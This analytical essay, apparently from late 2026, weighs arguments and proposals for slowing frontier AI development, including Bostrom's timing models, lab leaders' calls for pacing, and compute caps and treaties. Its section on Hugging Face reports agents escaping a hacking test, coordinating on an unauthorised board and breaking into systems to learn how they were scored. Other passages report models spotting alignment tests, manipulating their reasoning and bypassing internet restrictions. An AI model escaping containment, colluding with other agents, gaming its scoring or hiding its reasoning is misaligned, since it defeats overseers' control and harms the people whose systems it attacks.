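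AI might offer faster economic growth as well as longer lives. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs that growth against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

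Economists usually describe this with a parameter called γ (gamma):

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here u is how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, and ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive at all. When γ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of c instead. Each time a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to them if γ is 1, a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3.

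Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a planner considers only the standard of living that survivors end up with. The planner should stop the AI once another year's growth is no longer worth another 1% risk of extinction.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
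|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% |

The three planners agree on every fact. The first accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction because survivors would be about 55 times richer, while the others think people who are already fairly comfortable would gain little from the extra money.

Jones also finds that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI reduces mortality. When γ is 2, the planner would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction in a single gamble, even for unlimited wealth. If success also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the limit would rise to 57%, because a second lifetime is worth about as much as the first, whereas extra wealth is worth less the more people already have. Anyone who wants to justify a large risk therefore has to show that AI will make people live longer, not just make them richer.

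### Whether future people count

The discussion so far has treated extinction as bad only because it would kill the people now alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers everyone who might live later. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. At that scale, every second of delay in settling space means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

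Bostrom concludes from this that safety should come before speed, although it seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny part of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion, a threshold several million times lower than when only people now alive are counted.

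The argument requires that future lives would be good, that they count as much as present ones, and that the delay prevents extinction instead of postponing it. It also leaves out other dangers, such as nuclear war, that could end humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes them. By Bostrom's account of the model, humanity should launch AGI once another year of safety work would improve its chances of survival by no more than the other dangers would reduce them. If those dangers amount to 0.3% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches about 3%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors should be willing to accept even more.

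According to the 2003 paper, people who care only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out that balance. Critics think that how to strike it for existing people is the wrong question. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. The critic says that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet nothing has gone wrong on a view that counts only the welfare of existing people.

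Bostrom answers that he doesn't claim this view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. He adds that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Both sides have a point, since people seem to care about humanity's future, but far less than the 2003 argument requires.

Even moderate concern for future generations, without counting trillions of possible lives in space, supports much more patience than Bostrom's later model does. If someone cares about all future generations together as much as about everyone alive today, extinction is twice as bad, and the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.375. If they care ten times as much about future generations, it falls to about 0.07.

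### Guesses, wasted delays and consent

The calculation depends on the chance that AGI would kill everyone, which nobody knows, and on how much a year's delay would change that chance, which is even harder to estimate. Bostrom therefore lets the decision depend on evidence. In his final model, researchers begin with no idea which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, is correct. They test the system as they make it safer, launching sooner if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. In one scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Using test results is clearly better than choosing a date in advance, but the tests he assumes usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, a difference that could decide whether to wait.

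A delay may also achieve nothing. If a year's delay has only a 50% chance of helping, then to be worthwhile it must cut the risk by 1.5 points when it does help. A delay may even do harm. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause in training, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the stages in between. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause later, and one that only benefits rivals could leave AI in less careful hands. Suppose a year's delay has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by two points, a 30% chance of changing nothing, and a 20% chance of raising it by one point. The average cut is 0.8 points, only slightly more than the 0.75 needed to justify the delay. The case for a delay therefore depends on what people would do with the time.

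Bostrom also considers what would happen if medicine ended ageing before the launch of AGI. In the scenario above with a starting risk of 80%, this would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and one critic complained that he never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life over the next few decades. Others pointed out that extinction isn't the worst outcome. If AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude, reducing the risk is worth more than it is in any of these models.

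In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit raised a different kind of objection, about consent. He argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that analyzing the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. That defends doing the calculation, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission, even after correctly calculating that an operation would lengthen the patient's life.

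A delay would affect billions of people, whose interests differ enormously. By the simple formula, a one-year delay is good for a healthy 20-year-old if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, it would have to cut the risk by about 10 percentage points. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

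Averages can hide such conflicts. Another critic noticed that Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would slightly raise average life expectancy if the other 3% could then live 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that trade, so a higher average can't be enough to justify a launch.

The people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. So the argument from consent supports waiting only if we add another premise, such as that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to save them from an existing one. Many people believe this about medicine, where doctors may not kill one patient to save two. It also matters that extinction is permanent, while voters can end a delay they come to regret.

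### Disagreements about facts and about whose lives count

Several of the inputs are factual questions that people could in principle answer: how many deaths AGI would prevent, how dangerous it is, and whether a year of safety work would cut the risk by two percentage points or not at all. Evidence can't settle how much future people count, how much an extra century of life is worth to someone who has already lived one, or who has the right to risk other people's lives.

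The moral disagreements matter most when a delay would reduce the risk only slightly. If a year's delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, it is worthwhile whether or not future people count. If it would raise the risk, concern for future people is a reason not to delay. But if it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, someone who counts only people now alive should usually want to go ahead, while someone who gives full weight to future generations should usually want to wait, even if they agree on all the facts.

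## Why some who think AGI is here or near want to slow down

In Nick Bostrom's model, the best time to pause is often just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system. In 2026 many of the people who build frontier models came to think that such a time had arrived or soon would, although few of them put it in terms of AGI. Their case has four premises:

1. AI is at or near human level in the abilities that matter most for safety.
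2. AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI.
3. Developers have already lost control of existing systems in practice.
4. Developers could use extra time to fix this.

Someone who accepts all four premises, none of which is that AGI exists, should expect AI's capabilities to grow beyond human control unless companies slow down.

### From the July letter to Wang's warning

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the U.S. government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter has between 1,171 and 1,224 signatories, depending on the copy, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to an early count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier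 Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, with nearly 10% at Anthropic and 2% at Google DeepMind.

The letter calls for the ability to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed it while saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer wanted slower development in July.

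Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in "An Alien Mind", an essay published on OpenAI's website on September 6. He called for "extreme caution" and expressed concern that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He also wrote that no company had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI to follow human intentions and values) to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards.

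Around the same time, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic, warning that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the probability of this happening within ten years above 10%. That figure is an informed guess, but it is unusual for a company's safety staff to say this about its product.

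On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that we must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan, which would not halt training, starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide.

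The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes replies from Sam Altman, who wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who wrote, "Dario is right". This was a change for Altman. According to Inc. Russia, he had criticised a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, partly because it didn't explain where a pause was needed.

On November 22, two days after a mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that superintelligence was close and that he found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits. He added in a later post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that "this path is not inevitable". He wants the industry to leave what he calls its default path,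 but he does not call for a pause in the later post or in the essay's quoted passages.

### Whether AI is capable enough to be dangerous

A model that can't run a shop can still be dangerous if it can break into computers or build its successor. Showing that a model has dangerous capabilities is therefore easier than showing that AGI exists.

It is probably true of hacking. Pachocki says models are already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. OpenAI reported in November that its model GPT-6 Cyber had developed working attacks on 948 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. An earlier model with the same research harness had done so for 166.

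Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), argues that the remaining gaps between models and people "are no longer intelligence". He thinks the gaps are in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He expects models to automate AI research because he thinks it demands less intellect than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid.

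But a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas an AI researcher has to decide which expensive experiment to run and what an ambiguous result means. Know-how, infrastructure work and experimentation may also make up most of the job. OpenAI's internal figures for October suggest this. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

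### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures of how much AI helps their researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in.

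OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows rapid improvement:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Estimated success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Just over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The agents are evidently useful, but as OpenAI says, research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't speed up as much as such figures might suggest.

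Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Their research output may have grown by less. If it grew with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, it would only have doubled. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from standard economic models that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

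Anthropic also said in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. There is some reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

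Until the autumn, the public had no good evidence that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

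METR's broader judgment was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its rough estimate was 80%. If S is the total speed-up and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone is

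$$1+0.8\,(S-1)$$

This gives 1.24 if the true speed-up is 1.3, 1.8 if it is 2, and 2.6 if it is 3. So even METR's central estimate implies slightly less than a doubling due to AI, at one company, over a year at most.

METR lists several reasons why it could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A change in training method like this can speed up progress without any automated research.

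The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by the released models, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has kept internal, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. Both reasons are believable, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of the case.

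The evidence supports the premise that AI does a growing share of AI research, but it doesn't show that the process will sustain itself. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

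### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. About a week later, on July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems.

In an independent investigation dated August 26 and listed in its *Featured Research*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

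This motive makes the incident less like a rebellion, but not much more reassuring. The agents were trying to succeed at a test by means their developers would have forbidden, and every company trains its models by scoring them. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

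Better containment might have stopped these agents, but containment has to improve as agents get better at escaping, and developers need to notice when it fails. Pachocki, like Gary Marcus, worries that a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting such failures. He says advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and can complete some complex tasks without writing any.

Testing before release has a similar weakness. METR's *Notes* describe a November study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The study found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only for the test.

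Control has therefore failed in practice, though Amodei accepts that so far nobody has been hurt and the economic damage has been minimal. He claims that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the figure of 6 to 12 months is his own estimate.

### Whether developers would use the time well

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

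OpenAI's records offer some support for this. Human effort on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and grew especially quickly after the break-in. The company also used much of its Astra computing time between July 20 and August 6 to test safety and security improvements.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used on Astra-class models in the affected kind of training fell by 59.2%, but their use of other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. On these figures, total use fell by only about 2%. Slowing work on one model can therefore speed up work on others. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pacing should also cover what companies do with the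 computing power that a restriction frees.

Pachocki himself writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this circular. The argument isn't entirely circular, because smarter models can find flaws that older ones miss. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings with proposed fixes to the Linux maintainers after its November tests. But a company could give defenders its best existing model without immediately training a more capable one. The argument for speed is strongest if a less careful rival is about to have the same abilities.

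OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will solve alignment. If they can, slowing AI research would slow safety work too, and a pause could achieve less than Amodei expects. That depends on AI being at least as good at safety research as at making models more capable. Mowshowitz mentions a November finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If later models have the same weakness, automation will widen the gap between capabilities and safety that the slowdown is meant to close.

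### Who says both that AGI exists and that AI should slow down

Hardly anyone has clearly said both that AGI has arrived and that AI should slow down. Altman and Amodei want a slower pace, but Altman denied having AGI shortly before Astra's release, and Amodei writes in his essay about the time before models reach critical levels of capability. Pachocki describes superhuman hacking but doesn't call the models AGI in the passages quoted here. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote when he signed the July letter that companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which means they hadn't built it yet. Wang likewise says superintelligence is near.

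Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, and his company endorsed the letter, but a company's endorsement doesn't establish what its president wants.

Dean Ball reportedly described Claude Opus 4.5 as more or less AGI, and later joined OpenAI and signed the July letter. But he said he didn't know "whether or when it may be necessary" to slow development, only that the world needed a plan for doing so. He therefore supports preparing for a slowdown, which is different from supporting the slowdown itself.

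Musk comes closest to saying both that AGI is here and that AI should slow down. In September he endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, without saying how much slower he wants to go. In November he called the Riemann proof "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence". Taken literally, that puts AI well past AGI. But by then the White House had used "Super Intelligence" in the title of an accord about companies' ordinary safety controls, so Musk may have meant the phrase as little more than a grand name for AI.

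### Why opponents of superintelligence don't need AGI to exist

Many of those who want to stop AI development altogether reject the claim that AGI has arrived, or ignore it. They want to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, and today's models matter to them mainly as a step towards it. In October 2025, Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. People could sign the statement without having an opinion on whether today's chatbots are AGI.

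Mowshowitz makes the most general version of the argument in *AI #197*. He says that nobody has a good plan for keeping people in charge even if a superintelligence turns out to be aligned, and that there is no reason to think developers could align one. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build it. His argument would apply equally if AGI had arrived in 2023 or were still five years away.

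Announcing AGI may even weaken the case for stopping, because if the next year is uneventful, the public may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Campaigners who have asked governments to stop before AGI would also have to explain why it isn't too late. They can more simply say that the dangerous systems are still to come and that little time remains. After METR's November report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", a forecast that is alarming because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

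### Whether the warnings are marketing

Rod Trent, who writes a technology newsletter, says Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. He argues that warning that a product could take over the internet also advertises how powerful it is, and that "slowing the frontier" protects the companies already at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

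Altman partly agrees with the critics. According to Inc. Russia, he said that many safety concerns are justified, but that some people may be using real risks, consciously or not, to argue for giving a few companies control of the technology. Ball's remarks add to this suspicion because he had said that open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 could undermine the leading companies' business. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Romero, went further and called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

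The companies did give something up in several of their actions. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, and Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. But it offered customers a cheaper new model at the same time, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given safety concerns. This was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff that 2027 was the earliest likely date, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November.

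Musk may also have a financial motive for his support, since Anthropic buys a large amount of data-centre capacity from him. Any coordination that kept new competitors out would benefit all three men.

The marketing theory fits individual employees less well. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic shortly before the share sale, and *AI #195* reports that he has pledged to donate his equity. More than a thousand employees, many at companies that compete fiercely with one another, signed the July letter. Some of them could profit from rules that protect their employers, but they could also lose a lot of money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares.

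The best evidence that the risks are real comes from people who don't gain from the warning. The break-in at Hugging Face was not staged to help Anthropic sell shares. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. It had not expected to find much acceleration when it began its investigation. But even its November report could serve Anthropic's interests, because investors may welcome the same doubling in the speed of progress that frightens safety researchers.

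## What slowing down would consist of: pacing, pause or ban

Someone who accepts the warnings still has to say what should stop. By December 2026, proposals ranged from a two-week wait at one company to a worldwide ban. They are easiest to compare on five points: what stops, what continues, who decides, how others check compliance, and what allows a restart.

The table covers Dario Amodei's plan for pacing, the pause that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project want, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a ban drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. An operation is a single addition or multiplication by a computer.

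| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who decides | How others check | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Using a new model to build the next one, for 60 to 90 days; training that fails safety standards | Most training, research and sales | Companies now, a government agency under the proposed law | Evaluators inside the company | The end of the wait, or better safeguards |
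| Pause | AI research and development | Use of existing models | The US government, then the US and China together | Limits on computing power for AI research | High confidence in safety, or failed talks with China |
| Computing limits | Training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations; running a system above 10<sup>20</sup> per second | Everything smaller | Governments | Company records and controls built into chips | A decision to raise the limits |
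| Treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; research towards superintelligence | Existing applications | A coalition led by the US and China | Monitored chips in declared facilities | Agreement that development is safe |
| Ban | Superintelligence and dangerous steps towards it | Other AI development | National governments | Monitoring of chips and other inputs | A new law |

### Pacing

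The first step of Amodei's September plan, letting outsiders see what the company does, was the only one that Anthropic could take alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators from an organisation such as METR get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can talk to staff and publish their conclusions. Anthropic may remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely dislikes.

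Infobae points out that monitoring AI development is different from slowing it. Development would slow in the later steps, which depend on other people. Competing companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could agree on limits. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

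On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, not just when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests the models. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
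3. Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic also took steps of its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Small-scale research continued. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on greater capabilities, though safety and security research can use it immediately. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei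 calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

One objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

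The delay itself is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators with enough access could confirm the dates in future. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

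A more serious weakness is that these steps gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He also estimates that a 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push it back by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement.

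Waiting so long for each model gains only two months in total because the company continues its research with the old model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the last. In a 75-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken about 58 days with the new one. It loses about 17 days per generation, or about 69 days over four generations. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about 13 days over four generations.

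These numbers are invented, but they come out close to Lifland's estimates. They also show that waiting periods slow a company down more when AI is speeding up research more, which is an attractive feature. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same 75-day wait would set the company back more than 37 days per generation.

Lifland supports the waiting period, but he disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle. Amodei wants the law to set capability thresholds, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach has the advantage of leaving large but harmless models alone. However, it requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes about this. Mowshowitz expects that a company could fairly easily write a misleading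 risk report.

Amodei would leave the choice of threshold values to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It would need far more money and staff to overrule a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

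### Pauses that people asked for and pauses that happened

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

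The letter suggested that companies use the time to agree on safety protocols, but it didn't say what would happen if they hadn't agreed on any after six months. PauseAI, a protest movement founded that year, instead wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would then approve new training runs.

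The pauses that happened in 2026 were much narrower. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

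These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work quickly when it wants to. But OpenAI itself chose what to stop and when to restart, and its August restrictions on Astra mostly shifted computing to other models.

Governments can also suspend a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by September, so the suspension evidently did not keep the company from developing its next model.

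Lifland and the AI Futures Project want something much broader, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which the group calls Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would switch to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

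Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI has great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely. Plan B partly answers the first objection. On safety, Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He expects a slowdown to need many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it requires an international deal.

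Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The question separates objections to a unilateral pause from objections to any pause. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis answered a similar question at Davos in January, saying he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would follow.

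### Limits on computing power

In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a system. He wants these limits to prevent anyone from building a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Companies would account for the computation they use, and security features in the chips would help to enforce the limits.

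To see what the training limit means, imagine a company with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but large training runs usually achieve only about 40% of that. The time until the company reaches the limit is then

$$\frac{10^{27}}{100{,}000\times 0.4\times 10^{15}}=2.5\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

which is about 289 days. With a million chips, it would reach the limit in 29 days. At that point it would have to stop, even if the model was still improving.

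The limit on running a system would still allow many copies to work at once. If a model needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce one token and each copy writes 100 tokens per second, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would support a million copies. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so this limit alone would not have prevented it.

The main advantage of both limits is that counting operations doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. The main objection is that the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, in three years a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations will produce what would take 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> today. A cap also gives researchers a stronger reason to look for such improvements.

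Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. That would give them more time, but the cap would eventually cover training runs that universities and small companies can afford. They could also restrict the research itself, as MIRI proposes.

### A treaty over chips

MIRI's draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence for much longer than a corporate pause, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. The company in the example would reach the coalition's limit in seven hours. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI applications.

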